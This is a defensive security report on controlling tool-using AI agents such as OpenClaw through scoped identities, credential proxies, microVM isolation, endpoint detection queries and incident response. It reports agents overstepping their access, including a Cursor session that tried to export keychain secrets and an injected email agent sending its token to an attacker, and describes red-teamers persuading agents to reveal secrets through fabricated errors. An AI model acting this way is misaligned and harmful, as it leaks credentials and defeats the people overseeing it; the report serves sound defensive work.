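The online service is unlikely to notice that an agent has been hijacked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that anyone holding an ordinary API key can use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. An OAuth token is somewhat better because it carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `email.send`. But that scope doesn't restrict the task, the recipient or the content, so an agent allowed to answer a customer is also allowed to send a confidential contract to a stranger.

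### The case for controlling identity first

Some security specialists would therefore secure the agent's accounts first, wherever the agent runs. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* (2026) presents OpenClaw mainly as an identity problem, because the agent has its user's permissions but may do things the user never intended. The company sells identity-security products, but a good deal of evidence supports its argument. Summer Yue's agent deleted emails in an online account, and the researchers who reached OpenAI's private code in July used valid tokens.

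Tokens also leak from systems outside the VM. Palo Alto Networks cites a misconfigured database at the agent platform Moltbook that exposed 1.5 million API tokens. Even perfect isolation in a VM would not have protected an agent's Moltbook token. The damage from such a leak depends on what the token permits and how long it stays valid, and a company can limit both without moving the agent.

NIST also treats identity as a foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which it published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST wants every agent to have its own accountable identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. It also wants to separate what an agent may do from what the agent decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and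 technology don't fully meet every principle.

The weak part of the identity-first view is the assumption that it works "wherever the agent runs". On an ordinary laptop, an agent with a restricted account may find the employee's own logins and use those instead. Cruz's agent searched his machine until it found an API key that was not in its configuration. Identity controls therefore need some isolation to work, and Palo Alto Networks itself recommends a hardened container or a dedicated VM. The disagreement is mostly about where to spend money first. For an agent that works mainly with mail and online documents, starting with the accounts makes sense because most of what it could damage is there.

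### Accounts, permissions and owners

If each agent has a separate account, an administrator can identify its actions in a service's logs and restrict the agent without restricting its user. Microsoft offers such accounts through Entra Agent ID, part of its login system for companies. An agent with its own account can still work on someone's behalf. For this, Palo Alto Networks recommends delegation, which links the agent's actions to the responsible person, rather than impersonation, in which the agent signs in as that person.

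The account should have only the permissions the agent's task requires. This is easy for an agent that reads one calendar and much harder for a general assistant. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) lists an open question about how to set minimal permissions when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need. A practical approach is to start with read access and add a permission when the agent can't do useful work without it. This will annoy some users, but it is easier than working out later which permissions the agent never needed.

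Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, but they help much less if the agent also stores a refresh token. Palo Alto Networks would go further and grant each permission only while a task is running. This works well for an agent that opens the payroll system once a month, but an agent that checks mail day and night needs almost permanent access to the mailbox.

An employee may be able to give an application wide access to a work account by accepting a single request. Microsoft recommends requiring an administrator to approve sensitive scopes. The administrator can then refuse full mailbox access for an agent that only needs to read mail, but the approval cannot cover every instruction the agent will later receive.

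Each agent also needs a named person who can decide whether it should still exist. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft gives this decision to sponsors, who answer for the agent's purpose, while owners handle settings and credentials. Microsoft requires a sponsor but not an owner. It allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent, including some groups, so a company can satisfy the rule without making anyone feel responsible. The company would do better to name one person and a deputy.

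The last control is a way to suspend the agent without suspending its user. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, disabling one agent's identity stops it from receiving tokens and doesn't affect other agents. A token the agent already has may keep working until it expires, which is another reason to keep token lifetimes short. Sponsors can disable an agent but not turn it back on, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. This is sensible because a worried manager can act immediately, but someone with technical knowledge has to approve the restart.

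Microsoft also lets administrators block all agent identities in a company at once. It advises testing the policy in report-only mode first, because other Microsoft features may stop working. Neither option helps with an OpenClaw installation that uses an employee's own login, because Entra has no separate agent identity to disable. Some older agents built with Microsoft's tools also lack an agent identity and appear as ordinary applications.

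Many companies are far from this standard. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), the security company Token Security reports that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it studied had never been used but still had live credentials. It also found that 51% of the agentic chatbots' external actions relied on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Token Security sells products for this problem, and its sample may not represent companies in general. But its explanation is convincing. A fixed key is the quickest way to get a demonstration working, and the person setting up the agent often isn't a specialist.

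### Four failures that NVIDIA's testers kept finding

NVIDIA's AI Red Team spent six months attacking agents that ranged from coding tools to always-on assistants. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which the company published on 30 July 2026, the team describes four failures that recurred in the agents it could exploit:

- Anyone on the internal network could use the agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user of the network.
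- The agent had tools that could run arbitrary code. Even a harmless-looking request to install a package could run an attacker's program.
- Nothing restricted the agent's outbound connections, so attackers could send data out or control the machine directly.
- The agent could read secrets in plain text. The testers found tokens in code repositories, settings files, command histories and environment variables, which are values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

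When an agent's network restrictions worked, the testers could not send stolen credentials to an outside server, but they could often get the agent to reveal them in the chat, which users needed. They started with ordinary tasks, deliberately caused errors, and gradually persuaded the agent that the errors had something to do with its secrets. The agent eventually displayed the secrets to help solve the problem.

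The finding also counts against a common suggestion, made by Palo Alto Networks, to put secrets into the agent's environment at run time instead of keeping them in plaintext files. NVIDIA considers this reasonable for a conventional program but unsafe for an agent that can run commands, because one command can print every environment variable. NVIDIA's objection is stronger, since an attacker who controls the agent can run that command.

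NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each attack succeeded, so readers can't tell how common the failures are elsewhere. It also concentrates on agents that people reach through chat. A private agent with one user is less exposed to the first failure but may have the other three. NVIDIA puts controls on who may use the agent at the top of its ranking, followed by a sandbox, network restrictions and protection of secrets. This order doesn't fully support the identity-first view, because it puts isolation ahead of the agent's own credentials.

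### How a credential proxy handles a request

A credential proxy, such as the one in NVIDIA's OpenShell, lets an agent use an account without holding the password or token. For an agent that checks a mailbox, a typical design works as follows:

1. An administrator gives the real token to the proxy and specifies which mail service may receive it. The agent gets a placeholder, a string that the mail service would reject.
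2. The agent prepares a request for new messages, puts the placeholder where the token belongs and sends the request to the proxy.
3. The proxy reads the request and checks it against its rules. These can cover the destination, the type of action, the size of the request and the number of requests per hour.
4. If the request passes, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to the mail service over an encrypted connection.
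5. The mail service returns the messages. A careful proxy removes any copy of the token from the response before passing it to the agent.
6. The proxy logs which credential the agent used and where, but not the secret itself.

Some designs leave out the placeholder. In the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), each agent sends its requests to a local address without any key, and a proxy in a separate container beside it adds the key. An earlier audit had found credentials scattered across start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that every user could read. Now, an attacker who takes over the agent's container can send requests through the proxy but cannot copy the keys.

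A small test suggests that this protection works. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential vault made by their own company, Corvic AI, and all 16 checks gave the expected result. Code inside the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, but the credential did not appear in its environment, in the file locations they checked or in the request as the code saw it. They also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, and none received the credential.

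The test covered one connection to GitHub and one to an economic data service, but not redirects or a compromised destination. The economic data connection failed because the vault put the key in a part of the request that the service did not check. No secret leaked, but proxies have the ordinary drawback that someone has to configure and test each service separately, as this failure shows.

A proxy also collects many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite an incident in June 2024, when Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for hosted applications. It advised the affected customers to replace their secrets. A company should therefore protect the proxy more carefully than any single agent, and give it only the credentials its agents need.

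### Requests that a proxy will still approve

A proxy prevents theft of the token, but a hijacked agent can still use the proxy to do anything the rules permit. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. If the rules allow the agent to send mail, the proxy adds the real token to a fraudulent message as it would to a genuine one.

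Kenney and colleagues reflect this limit in their risk scores, which combine likelihood and impact on a scale from 1 to 25. They estimate that a vault reduces the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, the risk from indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12, and the risk from an agent with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These are expert judgements, not measurements, but it is notable that a vendor rates its own type of product so low at preventing misuse.

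Narrower rules can provide some of the missing protection. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a local broker that gives the agent permission for particular actions instead of access to a key. The broker checks that each web request follows a prescribed form, and it runs commands on remote servers itself, so the agent doesn't need the login for those servers either. This works better for predictable tasks, such as creating a ticket with a title and a description, than for open-ended correspondence, because a harmful email can have the same form as a useful one.

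For actions with serious consequences, a person may have to approve the specific request. *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) proposes adapting passkeys (logins that rely on a key held in a device) to agents. A person would sign a limited mandate for the agent and approve individual actions, and the system would record which person and credential authorised each one. This would tie permission more closely to a task than `email.send` does. But a signature proves only that someone approved the request, and approval fatigue is a risk here too.

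### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) combines a credential proxy with a microVM and a signed record of what leaves the microVM. Ghosh released the software as open source in October through Cygnux Labs. Each task gets its own microVM, which has no network card. Commands from the host, outside connections and finished work pass through a few channels that the host controls. At these channels, a separate program called the signer decides whether to permit an action and digitally signs the record of its decision.

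Credentials stay on the host. The agent sees a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real secret only in one specified part of a request to a listed service. The proxy blocks the request if the agent puts the placeholder anywhere else in traffic that the proxy reads. It also looks for the real secret in several encodings and removes it from responses. Before the microVM starts, the software leaves common credential files out of the agent's copy of the project.

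The agent's work comes back as a list of changes, and the signer must allow each file before the software writes anything to the developer's own copy. Changes to sensitive files, such as those that control automatic builds, also need the developer's explicit consent. This is stricter than SideKernel, where the agent edits the developer's files directly.

Each time a secret is used, the record includes its name and destination, but never its value. Anyone with the exported files can check offline whether someone altered the record after signing. If the signer stops responding, the software blocks all further commands and connections. One demonstration produced 102 signed entries, including 46 decisions. The signer's standard rules allowed all 39 connections in that run but flagged every one as worth attention, so a reviewer would learn little from the flags.

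All 13 automated tests of the complete system passed on 26 October. Ghosh also fed the software large amounts of malformed input, and found and fixed nine faults. The most serious could have let an unusual web address cause the proxy to send a real secret to the wrong site while the record showed only the approved one. Keeping secrets safe therefore depends heavily on the proxy's code being correct.

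The tests used scripted attacks, and no one has yet told a capable agent to escape from the microVM. Ghosh also says that the software controls which services an agent contacts, but not what it sends them. The software does not record each process inside the microVM, and an intact record does not prove that the work was harmless. All the published records come from a simple set-up in which the signer ran under the same user account as the main program, so another program under that account could have forged entries.

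These limits make Tracekit Box better for short coding tasks than for a permanent assistant. A microVM lasts one hour by default and cannot resume after it stops. The software also needs a Linux host with hardware virtualisation, which rules out most office laptops unless they run a Linux VM.

### A mail agent with two kinds of access

This example uses invented figures to compare what an attacker gains. An agent in a well-isolated VM sorts incoming mail and prepares replies for an employee whose mailbox contains 40,000 messages. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it.

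In the first set-up, the agent's VM stores a token that permits full access to the mailbox for 90 days. McKerchar imagines a simple email that asks the agent to reply with the contents of the password manager attached. An attacker could send an equally simple email asking for the mail token instead. The agent can send mail, so it sends the token to the attacker.

If this happens on day 10, the attacker has 80 days of access left and no longer needs the agent. A script that reads 20 messages per second could copy the whole mailbox in about 33 minutes. The attacker could also write to customers as the employee, or request new passwords for other services and delete the confirmation emails. Rebuilding the VM would not prevent any of this. A forwarding rule might keep sending mail to the attacker after the token expires.

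In the second set-up, the agent can read mail and save drafts, but cannot send or delete mail or change settings. Its token lasts one hour and stays in a proxy, which renews it automatically. The proxy also limits the agent to reading 200 messages per hour. If the mail service has no permission that allows drafting without also allowing sending or deleting, the proxy has to refuse requests to send or delete mail. The VM can connect only to the mail service and the AI model, both through the proxy.

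| | Full access for 90 days, token in the VM | Read and draft for one hour, token in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the token | The agent can send it to the attacker | The agent has only a useless placeholder |
| Use from another computer | Up to 80 more days | None, or up to one hour if the proxy itself leaks the token |
| Reading mail | All 40,000 messages in about 33 minutes | Up to 200 messages per hour, through the agent |
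| Getting the mail out | Direct download | Only through a draft that the employee sends, or another permitted channel |
| Sending, deleting and changing settings | Possible | Blocked |
| After a clean rebuild of the VM | The stolen token still works | Access ends unless the rebuild restores the attacker's instruction |

The one-hour limit accounts for less of the improvement than it seems to. An attacker who stole a fresh one-hour token could still copy the whole mailbox before it expired if there were no proxy. Even with the proxy, a hijacked agent can continue for much longer than an hour because tokens renew automatically. If the attack began at 6 p.m. on Friday and someone suspended the agent at 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent could read up to 12,400 messages in those 62 hours. The limit matters most once someone disables the agent's account, because any token still in use then expires within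 an hour. The employee can keep using the mailbox throughout.

Those 12,400 messages would not automatically reach the attacker. But if the agent also sends the employee summaries in a shared chat, anyone in that chat could see confidential text. The attacker could also have the agent draft a plausible reply to a supplier that contains a false bank account number. The proxy would allow that draft, so the employee has to check recipients, attachments and payment details before sending it.

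## Whether security teams can find, monitor and stop agents on their machines

An administrator can disable an agent's account or move the agent to a VM only after learning that the agent exists. This knowledge matters even more at a company that bans agents than at one that permits them, because employees who hide an agent cannot ask the IT department for a VM, a separate account or a credential proxy. The agent will therefore usually run on an ordinary laptop with the employee's own logins. Few of these employees are likely to isolate the agent themselves, since about half of the coding-agent users in the SideKernel survey had never used a sandbox.

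If a company can find and remove nearly all hidden agents, a ban is the safer policy. If it misses many, those agents run without isolation, and offering an approved VM might lower the total risk even though more people would use agents.

### Microsoft's hunting queries

With its February guidance, Microsoft published seven hunting queries, which search the previous 30 days of recorded activity for signs of trouble that have not raised an alert. They run in Defender XDR, which combines records from computers, accounts and cloud services.

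| Query | What it looks for | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtimes | Programs with "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot" in their name or command line | Whether the device belongs to an approved pilot, and who can reach the control page |
| Agent runtimes in the cloud | The same names in containers | Whether the workload belongs to a pilot, and where its image came from |
| Skill installs | Commands containing "clawhub install", with the rarest skills first | Whether the company approved the skill, and what ran after the installation |
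| Extension changes | New or changed files in the extension folders of the code editor VS Code | The publisher, and the programs the extension started |
| High-privilege app consents | Applications with wide access to the company's online services | The business need, the publisher and any sudden change in access |
| Listening ports | Agent programs that have started to accept network connections | Whether the agent needs the connection, and who can reach it |
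| Shells and download tools | Agent programs that started one of seven named tools | Whether the tool touched saved credentials, installed packages or contacted unusual addresses |

An unapproved agent is not necessarily a compromised one, so the analyst has to combine several results. Suppose the first query finds OpenClaw on an accounts department laptop that is not part of any pilot. The skill query then finds a skill that no other machine has. Two minutes after installing it, the agent started the download tool `curl`, and that afternoon an unfamiliar application gained full access to the employee's mailbox. Each event could have an innocent explanation, but together they resemble the poisoned-skill chain Microsoft described closely enough to justify disconnecting the laptop.

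On an approved pilot machine, `curl` might be part of the agent's normal work, so the analyst would need a record of the skills and destinations the company had approved for that agent. A ban makes this part of the job easier because every confirmed installation is at least a breach of policy.

Five of the seven queries depend on names. Four look for OpenClaw's current and former names, and the skill query looks for one particular command. They would miss a different agent, a thoroughly renamed copy of OpenClaw, or a skill that someone copied into the folder by hand. The query for shells also omits zsh, the standard shell on a Mac. An analyst can add names, but only for agents and tools they have heard of. The other two queries, for extensions and app consents, do not use agents' names, so many of their results will be unrelated to agents.

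Two queries also appear to need small corrections. The query for listening ports sorts by a time column that the previous step removed, and the cloud query refers to a column called `Filenames` although its filter uses `FileName`.

The use of stolen credentials is harder to detect, because requests made with them can look like legitimate automation, as in step 4 of Microsoft's chain. According to TechRadar, endpoint protection and firewalls do not automatically block activity that uses approved credentials. If the attacker sends the requests from another computer, the employee's laptop has no record of them, and the security team has to search the online service's logs.

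### Alerts that fit both a developer and an intruder

Rules that detect suspicious behaviour can catch previously unknown agents, but harmless coding agents also trigger them, as they did in Sophos's endpoint data. Sophos does not consider these alerts a fault in its rules, because the agents did what the rules were written to detect.

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, describes an ambiguous case on a developer's Mac. From 20 July 2026, its software flagged tunnel and VPN programs on the machine. On 23 July, a session of the coding agent Claude Code, started with an option for skipping permission prompts, did the following:

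1. A shell under Claude Code contacted a temporary public web address until its login page answered. It then sent a user name and password and downloaded a summary of spending figures.
2. The session opened a tunnel through the internet company Cloudflare, which made a service on the laptop reachable from outside without any change to the firewall.
3. The session installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running after a restart and to check the public link every minute.

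An intruder might do all this to keep access to a compromised machine, or a developer might do it to view a private dashboard from elsewhere. Elastic considers both explanations possible and does not choose between them. Several rules raised alerts, but none covered the whole sequence.

Elastic advises analysts to keep such alerts at high severity even if a trusted coding agent started the programs, and to reconstruct the session before deciding. Asking the developer may be quicker if the analyst knows whom to ask. Ben Beath of the technology consultancy Avanade says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that his company requires a named contact before an agent goes live. He finds many organisations cannot name one.

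Two other events in Elastic's article show why ignoring alerts about coding agents would be a mistake. In one, Claude Code read its own login from the keychain, the Mac's password store, which is documented behaviour. In the other, on a different computer, a session of the coding agent Cursor tried to export decrypted keychain entries and search them for tokens to other services. Elastic's software blocked the export, but a rule that allowed all keychain access by coding agents would have let it through.

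### What endpoint vendors offer

Microsoft Defender can now list agents without an analyst writing queries. Microsoft's documentation lists 23 supported agents and extensions, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. The list is much broader than the hunting queries. However, only three of its entries belong to the OpenClaw family, while Li and colleagues found thirty projects similar to OpenClaw. The documentation covers only Windows, although Microsoft also mentioned Macs when it announced the feature.

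The inventory shows each agent's user, device and version, and whether the agent approves its own actions. Analysts can trace which sensitive systems an agent might reach through its user's access. The feature is still in preview. It requires a Plan 2 licence, and Defender must be the active antivirus program. Microsoft states that discovery raises no alerts about agents on endpoints and does not assess their security settings, so someone has to check the list regularly.

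Defender finds agents only on machines that the company has connected to it. A company that isolates its agents in VMs should connect those VMs too, or its analysts may not be able to see the agents.

A second Defender feature, runtime protection, checks the user's prompt, each tool request before it runs and the tool's response for prompt injection. It can block an attack or only record it. The feature relies on the agent's hooks. Microsoft lists only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI as supported, although it has separately announced protection for OpenClaw on Windows. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) describes the range of protected agents as "narrow but important". Runtime protection makes an approved agent safer but does not enforce a ban.

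Microsoft's Intune settings hinder unauthorised agents by limiting outbound connections from Node.js, the software that runs OpenClaw, and restricting the Windows Subsystem for Linux, according to *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune*. Developers use both for ordinary work, so Microsoft warns that the settings could disrupt legitimate programs. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, can also find and manage OpenClaw on Windows.

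The security company CrowdStrike (2026) makes broader claims for Falcon Guardian, which it announced on 1 September. It says the product finds known and previously unknown agents on Windows, macOS and Linux, and lets a company decide which supported types may run. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) identifies the ability to block agents as the main addition to the earlier product. Falcon Guardian may find agents that it cannot block, because this control covers only supported types, which CrowdStrike's announcement does not list.

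CrowdStrike also told investors that agents' behavior is "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity". Falcon Guardian addresses this by linking each action to the prompt and tool call that led to it. This would have helped the analysts in Elastic's case, who saw the commands but not what the developer had asked for.

Simpler methods may be enough for finding OpenClaw itself. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) describes searching for installed packages and for computers that have looked up the address `openclaw.ai`. An installed package is better evidence, because an employee who only visits the project's website also looks up the address. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw Scanner* describes a free script that searches records a company's EDR software has already collected. The script installs nothing on the computers and sends no data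 outside the company.

No independent test of these products seems to exist. CrowdStrike tested its own protection against an attack that asked an OpenClaw bot to repeat messages from private channels on the chat service Discord. The protection blocked the request, but a single attack chosen by the vendor is weak evidence of reliability. A company can learn more by installing OpenClaw, a renamed copy of it and a less familiar agent on test laptops, then checking which ones the product finds and which it can stop.

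### How common unapproved agents are

Smith, the security consultant, notes that OpenClaw installs without administrator rights, so taking those rights away from employees will not keep it off their laptops. CrowdStrike's search tool therefore looks through each user's home folder and background jobs.

An allowlist, under which only approved software may run, is stricter. In IT Brew's article, Deepen Desai, chief security officer at the security company Zscaler, recommends one for AI agents and applications. An allowlist needs careful rules. If a company approves Node.js for its developers, OpenClaw may be able to run as well, because the program the operating system starts is Node.js.

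McKerchar writes that Sophos's monitoring teams have searched for OpenClaw installations, but he gives no count. The companies that spoke publicly about bans do not appear to have said how many installations they found afterwards. Most of the available numbers come from surveys, which measure what respondents believe about their companies.

The most widely reported survey is a poll of 685 chief information officers that the research firm Harris Poll carried out for Dataiku. Báo Mới's *81% doanh nghiệp mất kiểm soát các Agent AI* dates it to 9 to 29 July 2026 and lists eight countries. Dataiku sells software for building and governing AI, so it benefits if companies think they have lost control of their AI agents.

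Sources describe the poll's best-known figure, 81%, in two different ways. Decideo's *Etude Dataiku* and Alliancy's *Les DSI dépassés par les déploiements d'agents IA qu'ils ne maîtrisent plus*, both in French, report that 81% of CIOs have no control over agents created outside approved systems or never formally declared. In TechRadar's *Agentic AI is reaching the desktop. Is your security strategy ready?*, an employee of the computer maker Dell writes that 81% lack complete oversight of agents created outside approved systems. A CIO who monitors most of these agents would fit the second description but not the first. Because these accounts paraphrase the poll question, the milder version is safer to use.

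In the same poll, 90% of CIOs were confident that they could see and track every agent in their organisation, including those from outside the central IT department. The two figures can both be true, because a company can see an agent without being able to control it. But the 90% looks too optimistic beside a Dataiku poll of 600 CIOs from the previous winter. In Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026), only 25% reported full real-time visibility of all agents in production. Companies may have improved in six months, but the different wording of the questions probably explains more of the difference.

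In the winter poll, 54% of CIOs said they had found employees using unapproved AI. According to a report by the security company BlackFog, cited by CIO Dive, six in ten employees would use unapproved tools to meet a deadline. Some hidden use is therefore likely in any large company. But these figures cover AI tools in general, and Dataiku's questions about agents are not limited to software on laptops, so the results can't show how many laptops run an agent like OpenClaw. A company deciding on a ban would learn more from one search of its own machines than from these figures.

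### Responding to a compromised agent

Microsoft recommends a response plan that covers isolation, new credentials, a review of consents and an examination of the agent's workspace. In practice, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Cut off the host. The security team uses its EDR software to block the machine's network connections. The agent can no longer send data or receive instructions from outside. Leaving the machine switched on preserves evidence in its memory.
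2. Revoke the tokens. An administrator cancels the agent's access and refresh tokens at each service and replaces its passwords and API keys. This should include any other credentials on the machine that the agent could read.
3. Review consents and scheduled tasks. An application that the attacker got someone to approve has its own tokens, so it keeps its access after step 2. New tasks may be on the machine or in online services.
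4. Preserve the state. An investigator copies the whole `.openclaw` folder to restricted storage, including transcripts, memory and the schedule. This copy is for evidence only.
5. Rebuild the machine, following the earlier advice on backups.

Two people can do the first two steps at the same time. Someone working alone should normally cut off the host first, because a hijacked agent that is still online could pass the replacement tokens to the attacker. If the attacker is already using a copied token from elsewhere, revoking it is more urgent.

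Cutting off the host affects only that machine's network traffic, so it does not cancel a copied token. An attacker can use the copy to connect to the mail service from another computer until the token expires or an administrator revokes it. Some services can tie a token to one device or network, but a company has to set this up before the theft.

Automatic removal can interfere with the fourth step. CrowdStrike's removal tool for OpenClaw stops its processes, uninstalls the software and deletes scheduled tasks and the `.openclaw` folder. This works well for an unapproved installation that nobody has attacked, but after a suspected attack it would destroy much of the evidence, and the agent's tokens would still work at the online services.

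Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* cites Dataiku research in which only 10% of CIOs worldwide thought they could reliably identify and contain a problematic agent within one to two hours. In the United Arab Emirates, only 5% thought so, and 68% expected to need at least a day. A script with a full-access token could copy the 40,000-message mailbox in the earlier example in about 33 minutes, so even a one-hour response might be too late. Companies could save time by keeping a list of every agent's credentials and who can revoke each one.
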